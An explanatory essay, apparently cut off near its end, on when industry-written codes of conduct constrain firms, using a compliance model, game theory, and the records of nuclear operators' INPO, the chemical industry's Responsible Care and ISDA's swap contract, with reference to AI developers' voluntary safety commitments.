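# When industry-written codes of conduct constrain risky behaviour, from swap contracts to AI safety frameworks

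## What it means for a private code to bind

A private code is a set of rules that firms, or their trade association, write for their own conduct, without a legislature or regulator. Banks have written such codes for derivative contracts, interest-rate benchmarks and currency trading. Nuclear operators and chemical makers wrote theirs after disasters, and since 2023 the companies that train the most capable AI models have published their own. Some of these codes held for decades and others collapsed. A code binds when it changes what a firm does in a case where breaking the rule would be profitable. A rule that requires only what a firm would have done anyway does not bind, though it may still be useful.

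The question now matters for AI developers because the United States has chosen to rely largely on their promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83* as voluntary commitments. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stick to self-regulation. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the White House said in early December that the companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. It is an open question whether companies will keep such promises when a rival's faster release threatens to take their customers, but older industries have a longer record of facing that pressure.

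Enforcement means detecting and penalising breaches, which courts, regulators, peers, insurers or customers can do. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems once they are running, describes AI self-regulation as an arrangement in which the companies set the standards and enforcement relies on reputation, contract and pressure between firms. A public backstop is a regulator, court or law that can constrain firms when the private code fails or they ignore it. American stockbrokers work under a strong one. Their industry body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), writes rules and can fine, suspend or permanently bar a firm. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains that every brokerage must join and that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the rules and can change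 them.

Firms also sign codes to show counterparties, regulators or the public that they behave well. This is called adherence signalling, where adherence is a firm's formal statement that it accepts a code. The signal is useful only if signing is harder for a firm that intends to cheat, because otherwise buyers can't use it to tell honest firms from dishonest ones.

### Why firms write rules, and where the argument runs out

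Private codes can govern very large markets even when few people administer them. Rauterberg and Verstein (2014), in *Assessing Transnational Private Regulation of the OTC Derivatives Market*, studied over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that two parties make directly with each other and whose value depends on a price, rate or event. Hundreds of trillions of dollars of these contracts used standard documents from one trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), and had their payments calculated from one interest-rate benchmark, LIBOR, which the British Bankers' Association published. ISDA had a staff of about seventy in 2008, and the LIBOR operation never had more than a handful. Rauterberg and Verstein argue that the American and British governments chose to leave regulation of this market to private bodies, rather than simply neglecting it.

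In *The Limits of Private Ordering Within Modern Financial Markets*, the legal scholar Awrey (2014) sets out, and then attacks, the standard economic explanation of why competitors create shared rules. Counterparties offer poorer terms to a trader whose promises they don't believe. Traders therefore gain from rules that make their commitments credible, and because they keep most of that gain, they have good reason to pay for the rules. Standard terms and shared benchmarks also cut the cost of finding a counterparty, checking it and drafting a contract. Lower costs bring in more traders, and their trades give better information about prices and make it easier to buy and sell, which attracts still more traders. Competition is supposed to weed out bad rules, since users should leave them for better ones.

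Awrey objects that users of a successful code often cannot leave it. One reason is the network effect, the gain a firm gets from using a standard because many others already use it. Once a standard passes a certain size, newcomers join because everyone else is there, and a better alternative cannot get started. Whoever pays to develop the alternative will probably fail to attract enough users, and if it succeeds, competitors will use it without having shared the cost. Awrey cites work by Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati on government bonds issued between 1994 and 2003, many of which carried a clause that let a single holder block a restructuring. Even after debtor countries had found a way around the clause, issuers moved to majority voting slowly and unevenly. Awrey concedes that evidence of this kind is still scarce.

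Path dependency makes the problem worse. A firm that wants to change standards has to move its existing contracts as well as its new ones, and if the move costs more than the better standard is worth, it is rational to keep the old one. A whole market can therefore go on for years using rules that few of its members would choose if they were starting again.

The third limit is the power of the firms at the core of a market. Awrey distinguishes these firms, which run the rules or supply most of the trading, from the periphery of investors, corporate borrowers and other customers. Core firms can require the periphery to accept their rules in order to get something it needs. If a dealer will trade only on its preferred contract, for example, its customers must accept that contract or not trade. Awrey compares core firms to referees who bet on the matches they officiate. The betting might do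 little harm if teams could hire referees who promised not to bet, and could check that they kept the promise. It does a great deal of harm when there are few referees, all of them use a standard contract that allows betting, and nobody can find out who has bet.

Together, the three limits reverse the economic case. The more successful a code becomes, the less the firms that wrote it need to fear that users will leave, and the more room they have to abuse it. Awrey claims only that such codes are vulnerable to abuse, not that abuse has occurred, because an opaque market hides both honest and dishonest conduct. The danger is greatest where the same core firms write, interpret and enforce the rules.

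### The compliance condition

Economists treat breaking a rule as a choice like any other. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The deterrent on the other side of the scale is, as a first approximation, the probability of punishment times its size. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which amounts to an expected punishment of $100. A firm has one more thing to lose, namely the business of customers and counterparties who turn away from it. So a firm complies when

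G < p × F + L

where G is the gain from the breach, p the chance of detection, F the penalty, and L the business the firm can expect to lose.

The same rule with the same penalty can deter a breach or fail to, depending on the detection rate. Suppose a breach earns a firm 10 and carries a penalty of 50, ignoring lost business for now. At a detection rate of 5%, the expected penalty is 2.5, so the firm gains 7.5 on average by cheating. At 30%, the expected penalty is 15, so cheating loses money. The firm breaks even at 20%.

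A heavier penalty can compensate for weak detection, and at a 5% chance of detection anything above 200 would be enough. But Stigler explains that even a state cannot raise penalties without limit. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand, so the penalty for a small offence must be low enough that larger ones can be punished more. An industry association is more limited still, because it cannot imprison anyone and, where membership is voluntary, a firm facing a ruinous fine can resign. A penalty also deters less if a firm breaches the code repeatedly but pays only once. Stigler notes that the chance of at least one conviction in *n* offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which at 5% is about 64% over twenty breaches. With a single penalty of 50, the firm's expected penalty for all twenty is about 32, against gains of up to 200.

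That leaves L, which voluntary codes rely on most. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) measured it in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. Between 2001 and 2011, the British authorities normally announced a case only at the end, when the fine and any compensation were already fixed. A fall in a firm's market value beyond those payments could therefore count as lost reputation. From 341 cases, they kept the 40 in which no earlier leak or other company news could distort the measurement. Over three days around the announcement, the firms' shares fell by an average of 1.68% relative to the market, and the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine.

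When the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, its shares fell by an average of 2.62%. When the victims were third parties, as in money-laundering failures or market manipulation, the shares rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24%. The third-party group held only 14 cases, and the effect on the other group shrank, but remained negative, when Armour and colleagues put the messier cases back in. The difference makes commercial sense, since people who never traded with a firm can't take their business elsewhere.

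In the earlier example, whether the firm complies depends on whether the breach harms people it does business with or strangers. Suppose, for illustration, that detection stays at 5% and that harming people it does business with would, if exposed, lose the firm 450 in business on top of the penalty of 50. The expected cost of the breach is then 25, well above the gain of 10, so the firm complies. If the victims are strangers, the expected cost falls back to 2.5 and the firm cheats. In a VoxEU column on the same research, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should set much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties. This implies that a private code that relies on reputation alone will be weakest where the harm falls on the public.

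Every loss in the condition also depends on someone finding out about the breach. Awrey points out that this is hard when a rule leaves a judgement to the firm. An outsider has to work out what the proper standard was, whether the firm met it, and whether any failure was an honest mistake, usually without seeing the firm's books.

### Two games

The condition leaves out a firm's rivals, whose behaviour affects how much the firm gains from breaking a code. The two tables below show the main cases separately. Each cell lists Firm A's payoff first and Firm B's second. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their ranking matters.

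In the first, two firms each choose between two standards, Alpha and Beta. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory tests for AI models, includes a scenario of this type, in which matching on either option is equally good and a mismatch hurts both sides.

| | Firm B uses Alpha | Firm B uses Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A uses Alpha | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Firm A uses Beta | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a coordination game. If B uses Alpha, A immediately loses 3 by using anything else, without any inspector, tribunal or fine. So a code that settles which contract form or technical format everyone uses largely enforces itself. But it enforces only that firms make the same choice. In a simple example of Awrey's lock-in, two firms already using Beta would stay there even if it gave each of them 2 instead of 3, because a firm that switched alone would get 0.

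The second table describes a code that asks for restraint, such as a costly safety test before a product goes on sale.

| | Firm B complies | Firm B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm A breaches | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does better by breaching whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B complies and 1 instead of 0 if B breaches. The same is true for B. So both breach and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook form of a collective action problem. Drawing on the work of Robyn Dawes, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that such dilemmas persist even among people who fully understand the collective harm, as long as nobody enforces restraint. It adds that the incentive to breach grows with the number of players, because each one's restraint then achieves less.

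Enforcement changes the payoffs in the table. If a breach carries an expected penalty of 2, a firm that breaches gets 2 instead of 4 when the other complies, and −1 instead of 1 when the other also breaches. Complying is then better whatever the other firm does. But if only A has signed the code, only A faces the penalty. B breaches and gets 4, while A complies and gets 0. A would get 1 by leaving the code, so it has a reason to leave even if it signed in good faith.

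*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) places frontier AI in this second family because one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, yet each developer has a strong incentive to cut corners and leave most of the cost to its competitors. According to Thomas, a developer that spends more on safety releases later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors who pay for its next model.

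Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave under this sort of pressure in a laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants were paired in a race of at least five rounds. Each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor players' taste for risk made a significant difference to how often they chose Unsafe. The most robust predictor was whether the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was less stable.

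These patterns come from exploratory analysis, done after the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses failed. The game also differs slightly from the one in the table, because two Unsafe players earned more in a single round than two Safe ones, a structure game theorists call Deadlock. Even so, the experiment suggests that people match what their rival does, which the table leaves out, so both visible breaches and visible restraint can spread.

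Real codes often contain both games. Coordination gives every bank a reason to use the same interest-rate benchmark as its counterparties, but a bank that helps set the benchmark may still gain by skewing the figure it reports. Near-universal adoption of a code is therefore poor evidence that firms obey the parts of it that cost them money.

### Five questions

Whether a given code will bind turns on five questions.

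1. Who writes the rule? Firms know their business better than outsiders do, but core firms can write terms that suit themselves.

2. Who interprets it? A strict rule constrains little if the firm under it decides what it means. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds this arrangement in the voluntary commitments of AI developers, which define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results.

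3. Who detects a breach? This is p in the compliance condition. *Beyond Training* argues that firms which are also the only standard-setters cannot supply the independent authority that credible verification needs.

4. What does a breach cost? The answer covers penalties and lost business, and it depends on whether the victims are customers or strangers.

5. Does the rule bind rivals too? In a coordination game it hardly matters, because rivals have their own reasons to join. Where the code asks for costly restraint, a firm that complies alone pays for its rivals' freedom, and it will look for a way out.

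## Nuclear operators and chemical makers after their disasters, 1979 to 2013

Nuclear power and chemicals are a good first test of those questions, because in both industries an accident at one company hurt all the others. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In December 1984 gas escaping from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Both industries responded by writing their own codes of conduct. Nuclear operators sent inspectors into each other's plants, while American chemical makers let each firm assess its own compliance.

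### The nuclear operators inspect each other

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the year of the accident. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the idea to a panel that President Jimmy Carter set up. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the utilities' chief executives had incorporated INPO before the panel published its final report. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, counts 27 INPO members. It calls the arrangement unusual because the utilities oversee INPO but also gave it the authority to press any one of them to change. The NRC explains that they did so because they recognised that one utility's conduct affects all of them.

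INPO's own staff inspect a plant together with people on loan from other utilities. They judge its performance rather than its compliance with regulations, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO then briefs the chief executive, gives the plant a numerical grade and follows up on its findings, according to James Ellis, a former head of INPO. The chief executives also meet at a conference, where a poor grade is embarrassing, but the public never sees the reports. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

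A bad grade also raises what a plant pays for insurance. The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, makes reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any plant. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, calls this a suicide pact and argues that it explains why the industry acted so fast. He adds that INPO membership is voluntary only in theory, since a plant outside it would find insurance nearly impossible to get.

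Insurance can make a firm more careless, because someone else will pay for its accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists ways insurers can counter this, including monitoring policyholders, charging riskier firms more and refusing cover to those that ignore safety standards. INPO's inspections give nuclear insurers a basis for all three. Higher premiums or loss of cover can penalise an unsafe operator even when its customers cannot switch supplier, as was the case for most American households in the 1980s.

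The NRC, as the public regulator, backed up INPO's oversight. INPO normally kept its findings to itself, but it twice passed them to the NRC, according to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The NRC then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox call the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase from Joseph Rees's 1994 book, the main study of INPO.

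### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where the Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors. According to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, the NRC proposed a $30,000 fine in June 1984 for violations that included heating a reactor faster than the rules allowed. That December, INPO's evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" and described the problems as longstanding. A year later, according to the group, INPO concluded that the decline was continuing.

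On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant to shut down, citing misconduct by operators and failures by the company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed a major breakdown in its management. The company's president resigned in February 1988.

INPO had found the trouble 27 months before the shutdown, but its private grades and warnings from peers did not turn the company round, and the regulator's order stopped the reactors. Pate's rebuke may well have helped to remove the management, but by then the plant was already closed and losing money. The case therefore supports a limited claim for peer pressure, which identified a bad operator early and had more effect once the state had acted.

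### Did the plants become safer?

Reliabilityweb describes an industry that became safer, more reliable and more profitable. It credits self-regulation as only one of four causes, alongside leadership, a gradual change in safety culture and the work of first-line supervisors. One of its measures is the industrial accident rate from 1997 to 2010. This rate counts injuries to workers, so it is only indirect evidence about the risk of a reactor accident, and the series starts 18 years after INPO did.

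Severe nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether industry-written codes reduced the risk. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, cites an NRC estimate of about a 50-50 chance of another severe accident within twenty years. At those odds, twenty years without one would be about as likely as not.

There is also no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that nearly every firm in a concentrated industry tends to join a code at the same time, leaving no outsiders to compare with members. The NRC also regulated the same plants throughout. Plants that break down less sell more electricity, so operators had a commercial reason to make some of these improvements even without a code.

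In a September letter, INPO (1989) objected to the NRC's use of performance indicators to rank plants and put pressure on utilities. A utility may well speak more frankly to inspectors if it knows the regulator won't use the answers against it. But confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the inspectors are doing their job. POGO quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987, the year of the Peach Bottom order, that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. If that was true, the NRC was a less dependable backstop than Rees's gorilla metaphor suggests.

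### The chemical makers grade themselves

The chemical industry introduced Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the industry in 45 countries had adopted some version of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade group now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989. Its members needed to repair their reputation, as the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so a careful firm could do little on its own to protect its name.

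The association made the programme a condition of membership. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in total. King and Lenox stress that these practices specified what firms had to organise but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but named no amount, so a firm could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm set its own targets and submitted a yearly self-assessment signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never had.

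A trade association has reasons to be gentle with its members, because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another and the association depends on members' fees. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how slowly the supervision tightened. At first only a hired consultant knew how each member was doing. In 1996 the board began giving the names of the laggards to one of its committees, whose members and staff urged those firms to do more, and some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure. The board did not decide until 2000 to rank members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them, which brought the programme closer to INPO's comparisons between peers.

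### Did members cut their emissions faster?

King and Lenox tested the programme using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and product line would normally emit, and scored each plant on how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

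Members improved more slowly than non-members in the basic comparison. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but this stricter test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The decline sped up after 1990 because non-members cut their emissions faster, while members continued at roughly their earlier rate. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing public attention to firms that had not joined. They also concede that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990 than they were.

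### Why dirty firms join

Large firms, well-known firms and firms that made mostly chemicals were more likely to be members, as one would expect, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But firms that polluted heavily for their size and product line were also more likely to be members.

Economists call this adverse selection. When outsiders can't tell good firms from bad, a membership open to any firm appeals most to the bad ones. Suppose membership costs a firm 1, and the protection it gives is worth 2 to a clean firm and 5 to a dirty one, which has more to fear from lawsuits, inspectors and protesters. If nobody checks, both join, and the dirty firm gains 4 while the clean one gains 1. Now suppose the association expels members that miss its standard, and meeting the standard would cost the dirty firm another 6. The clean firm still gains 1 by joining, but the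 dirty firm would lose 2 and stays out, so outsiders can use membership to tell the two apart only when the standard is enforced.

Firms with poor environmental records also had less reason to improve after joining, because a company facing a lawsuit could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, whatever its emissions. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains why the better firms tolerated this. Companies such as Dow and DuPont were so large, and so closely identified with chemicals, that they gained from any improvement in the industry's reputation, even if other firms did nothing to earn it. If they had left, the programme would probably have collapsed.

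Lenox and Jennifer Nash checked whether adverse selection depends on how an association treats its members. Their 2003 study covered four trade-association programmes and more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms tended to join another. According to Lenox, the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling non-compliant members, while the less successful ones did not. Lenox presents the link to expulsion as speculation, and the study compared only four programmes, which also differed in other ways.

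Adverse selection also makes a code's effect hard to measure. If firms with difficult pollution problems are the ones that join, they may improve slowly for reasons unrelated to the code. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001, and looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. If local politics force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company to join, but the pressure in New Jersey does not directly change what Dow emits in Louisiana. This method, called instrumental variables, assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the next.

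Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that plants whose owners took part in the programme emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners did not. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the gap equalled about four years of reductions. The size of the estimate depends on the data and method. In an earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, they found no average difference in pollution per employee, and found increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution only in some versions of the test. They did not find that the programme reduced pollution on average in either the draft or the later paper.

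### The defence, and what auditors added

Defenders of Responsible Care had two good points. First, the programme covered more than toxic emissions. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized companies, all of which said they now demanded much more of the distributors who handled their chemicals. Nearly all had also involved more employees in relations with the local community. Second, it was not unusual to require plans without setting performance levels. Coglianese and Nash (2006) observe in *Management-Based Strategies* that the programme asked plants to assess their accident risks, write emergency plans and train staff, much as a section of the Clean Air Act does.

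The record was also better on accidents than on pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran looked at accidents serious enough to kill someone or put three people in hospital, and found that participation improved safety. An explosion injures the firm's own workers and wrecks its equipment, whereas routine emissions mostly harm strangers, so the compliance condition predicts that a code without penalties will have the least effect on emissions.

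The programme also changed. A spokesman for the association told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member had to obtain third-party certification. Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credits King and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme.

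It is less clear whether certification made plants safer. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, used data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 to compare members with non-members before and after the 2005 requirement. It found no statistically significant effect on accidents, though serious accidents are uncommon, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Audits can also check the wrong thing. Nash explains that the association's earlier, optional audits would confirm that a firm had a written plan for transport accidents without checking whether the plan worked.

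The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017. Members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2% over the same period, while the number of facilities reporting them rose by 14%. Without figures for comparable non-members, it is impossible to tell how much of either change is due to the code.

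### What two industries can show about sanctions

King and Lenox inferred from the contrast with INPO that a code may need explicit sanctions, imposed by outsiders who know enough to judge. The record of both programmes is consistent with this. INPO inspected its members closely, and an insurer or the NRC could make a bad result expensive. For its first decade, Responsible Care relied on firms' reports about themselves and expelled nobody. The certification results suggest that an outside auditor may still change little if the audit does not measure what matters or if failing it has no serious consequences.

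Outside pressure can also come from trading partners. The chemical distributors' association wrote its own code in 1991, largely because chemical makers wanted to know how their products were being handled. In 1995 it removed three members that refused an outside check of their policies, and it later removed nine more that refused on-site audits. Nash argues that the distributors accepted this because their suppliers could switch to other distributors, and because one common audit spared them a separate inspection by every supplier. Ford and General Motors applied the same kind of pressure when they required suppliers to certify their environmental management. These cases show that large firms can discipline the companies they trade with, but not that large firms can discipline themselves.

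Comparing INPO with Responsible Care also cannot isolate the effect of sanctions, because the two industries differed in many other ways. INPO had a few dozen members, which ran similar plants and shared the cost of a catastrophe. Chemical makers were far more numerous and made thousands of different products, and many could stay outside their trade association. When a White House commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

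Competition is the difference that matters most for other industries. Regulation shielded nuclear utilities from much of it, so they could spend heavily on safety without fearing that a cheaper rival would take their customers, while chemical makers that installed expensive pollution controls did face that risk. INPO's record is therefore evidence that firms will accept intrusive inspection when their rivals cannot profit from refusing it, but it offers little evidence of what firms would do if rivals could.

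## Swap dealers write a contract that courts enforce, 1985 to 2008

Unlike the nuclear utilities, banks that deal in derivatives compete for the same customers. They still agreed on a standard contract in the 1980s, and by 2011 more than nine in ten over-the-counter derivative trades used it. Courts enforce the contract, and it has worked well for settling what two trading partners owe each other, but it did much less to limit the risks they created for everyone else.

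A swap is an agreement to exchange one stream of payments for another. Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at an interest rate that moves with the market and fears that rates will rise. It can agree to pay a bank a fixed 6.5% a year on $100 million and receive the market rate in return. If the market rate averages 8% over the year, the bank pays the company the difference of $1.5 million, which offsets the higher interest on its loan. If the rate averages 5%, the company pays the bank $1.5 million. Neither side hands over the $100 million, which traders call the notional amount and use only to calculate the payments.

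Swaps grew out of loans that companies used to get round currency controls. Governments restricted the movement of money across borders after the Second World War, so two multinationals would sometimes each lend to the other's foreign subsidiary, Awrey explains. When governments lifted the controls in the 1970s, firms dropped the loans but kept exchanging the payments. IBM and the World Bank made the first reported swap in 1981 (Klementiev, 2025, *ISDA master agreement as a source of lex mercatoria*).

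A dealer takes the other side of a customer's swap and then looks for an opposite trade with someone else. In principle it earns a fee or a margin whichever way interest rates move. This works only if the two contracts match. If a court reads a clause differently for each customer, the dealer may owe money on one trade that it cannot collect on the other. In the early 1980s dealers used rival forms and negotiated the paperwork trade by trade, so mismatches were likely and every deal was slow.

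In 1985 a group of dealers founded the trade body now called ISDA. They hired a law firm in London and one in New York. That year they also published a glossary of standard terms for interest-rate swaps. The first full contracts followed in 1987. A 1992 version covered all kinds of derivatives, and ISDA revised it in 2002 after the financial turmoil of 1998.

### What the contract contains

Two firms sign one Master Agreement, which sets the standard terms for all the trades they make under it. In a Schedule, they choose between the options in those terms and record any changes. Their traders can then agree a deal by phone and follow it with a short Confirmation giving the price, dates and amounts. Many pairs also sign a collateral annex, which sets out when the side that owes money must hand over cash or securities as a guarantee.

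The Master Agreement lists the events that allow a firm to end its trades early. Events of default are failures by one side, such as missing a payment or going bankrupt. Termination events are changes that are neither side's fault, such as a new law that makes a trade illegal. If a creditor tried to force a firm into bankruptcy, the firm had a fixed period to contest it before it counted as a default. The 2002 version of the agreement cut that period from the 30 days allowed in the 1992 version to 15. Some lawyers objected that a slow court clerk could take longer than 15 days just to issue a summons. Rauterberg and Verstein defend the shorter period because it gives firms in every country the same deadline, however slow the local courts are.

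A firm whose trading partner has defaulted may also hold back its own payments. The contract left unclear how long the firm could withhold them, and after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the question reached the English courts in *Lomas*. ISDA, the dealers' association, argued for an essentially unlimited right to withhold payment, and the courts' rulings were consistent with that. Dealers had written the rule, but judges decided what it meant, whereas chemical makers under Responsible Care faced no such outside interpreter.

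### Netting, and the laws it needed

The most valuable term in the contract is close-out netting. When one side defaults, the other can end all their trades at once, put a current value on each, and combine the values into a single sum that one side owes the other.

Suppose a dealer's trading partner fails. It owes the dealer 100 on some trades, and the dealer owes it 80 on others. The failed firm can pay its creditors 30% of what it owes them.

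| | Without netting | With netting |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer pays the failed firm | 80 | 0 |
| Dealer's claim on the failed firm | 100 | 20 |
| Dealer recovers 30% of its claim | 30 | 6 |
| Dealer's loss on its claim | 70 | 14 |

Without netting, the dealer must pay the 80 it owes in full and then claim alongside the other creditors, recovering 30 of the 100 it is owed. Netting lets it subtract the 80 from the 100 and claim the remaining 20, of which it loses 14.

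The 56 that the dealer saves comes from the failed firm's other creditors. Without netting, the failed firm would collect 80 from the dealer and pay it 30, leaving 50 for the others. With netting, it collects nothing and pays the dealer 6, so the others have 56 less to share if the recovery rate stays the same.

Two firms cannot secure netting by contract alone, because the other creditors never signed the agreement and insolvency law exists largely to protect them from a creditor who grabs assets first. In the United States, an automatic stay stops creditors from seizing a bankrupt firm's property. The bankrupt firm can also normally choose which of its contracts to keep. In the example, it would keep the trades on which the dealer owes it 80 and abandon those on which it owes the dealer 100, and the dealer would again lose 70.

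Congress first exempted some commodity and forward contracts from the stay in the Bankruptcy Code of 1978, according to *Derivatives and the Bankruptcy Code* (Edwards and Morrison, 2004). Amendments in 1982, 1984 and 1990 extended the exemption to other financial contracts, including swaps.

To achieve the same result around the world, ISDA drafted a Model Netting Act, which legislators could adapt to make close-out netting and the seizure of collateral valid in an insolvency. Awrey reports that by November 2014 at least forty jurisdictions had adopted netting laws based on ISDA's guidance. ISDA also commissioned legal opinions on whether its terms would be enforceable in each country and shared them with its members, so a dealer could check them before trading with a foreign firm.

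The contract therefore depends on the state more than its private origin suggests. Each contract names a governing law, usually that of England or New York, and national courts interpret it under that law. For this reason, Klementiev rejects some scholars' view that the contract is a form of merchants' law separate from any country's law. When Britain left the European Union, ISDA issued versions under French and Irish law rather than a contract tied to no country.

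### Why dealers adopted it and mostly obeyed

Each dealer benefited from using the common form because it saved on drafting and let the dealer match one customer's trade with another's. Each new user made the form more useful to other dealers, which encouraged more of them to adopt it.

The core promises are also easy to police. If a firm misses a payment, the other side knows that day, so the chance of detection in the compliance condition is close to one. The injured firm can immediately withhold its own payments, end the trades, keep any collateral and sue for the rest. It has every reason to do so because the loss is its own, and it does not need an inspector or trade association to act.

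Users seem to have gone to court less often than such a legalistic contract would suggest. Biggins, in *‘Targeted Touchdown’ and ‘Partial Liftoff’*, notes indications that formal litigation has been rare relative to the size of the market. This may be because a firm with the right to terminate and keep collateral seldom needs a judge. Firms that trade with each other every day may also prefer to settle quietly, in which case the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often they break the rules.

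### A rule that dealers did not enforce

The Master Agreement clearly required a firm to get its trading partner's written consent before transferring a trade to someone else. But for years, hedge funds in the credit default swap market often ignored this requirement.

In a credit default swap, the buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if a named borrower defaults. Most of these contracts ran for five years, but hedge funds often wanted to get out sooner. One fund said that passing a trade to a third party was cheaper than paying the fee dealers charged to cancel it. The original dealer might learn of the change only when the third party sent it a premium. Because buyers paid premiums quarterly, that could take 90 days or more.

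*Credit Derivatives* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes the result. Dealers were already struggling to confirm trades because many faxed each confirmation to the other side, which checked it by hand and faxed it back. Meanwhile, large firms' average number of credit-derivative trades rose from 644 a week in 2004 to 1,450 in 2005. By the end of September 2005, the 14 largest dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed trades, of which 97,650 were more than 30 days old and 63,322 more than 90 days old. Transfers made up 13% of the dealers' trading volume that month but 40% of the confirmations more than 30 days late.

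An unconfirmed trade is still a contract. Mark Davies, head of global credit derivatives trading at the investment bank Bear Stearns, told an ISDA conference that dealers saw the backlog as a purely operational problem, according to *Dealers set to eliminate most unconfirmed trades by mid-2006*, a report on the trade site Risk.net. This view had some merit. Only two of the dealers GAO interviewed had lost $1 million or more on an error that arose from their backlog. Hedge funds also passed nearly all their trades to other dealers, which were usually safer counterparties than the funds themselves.

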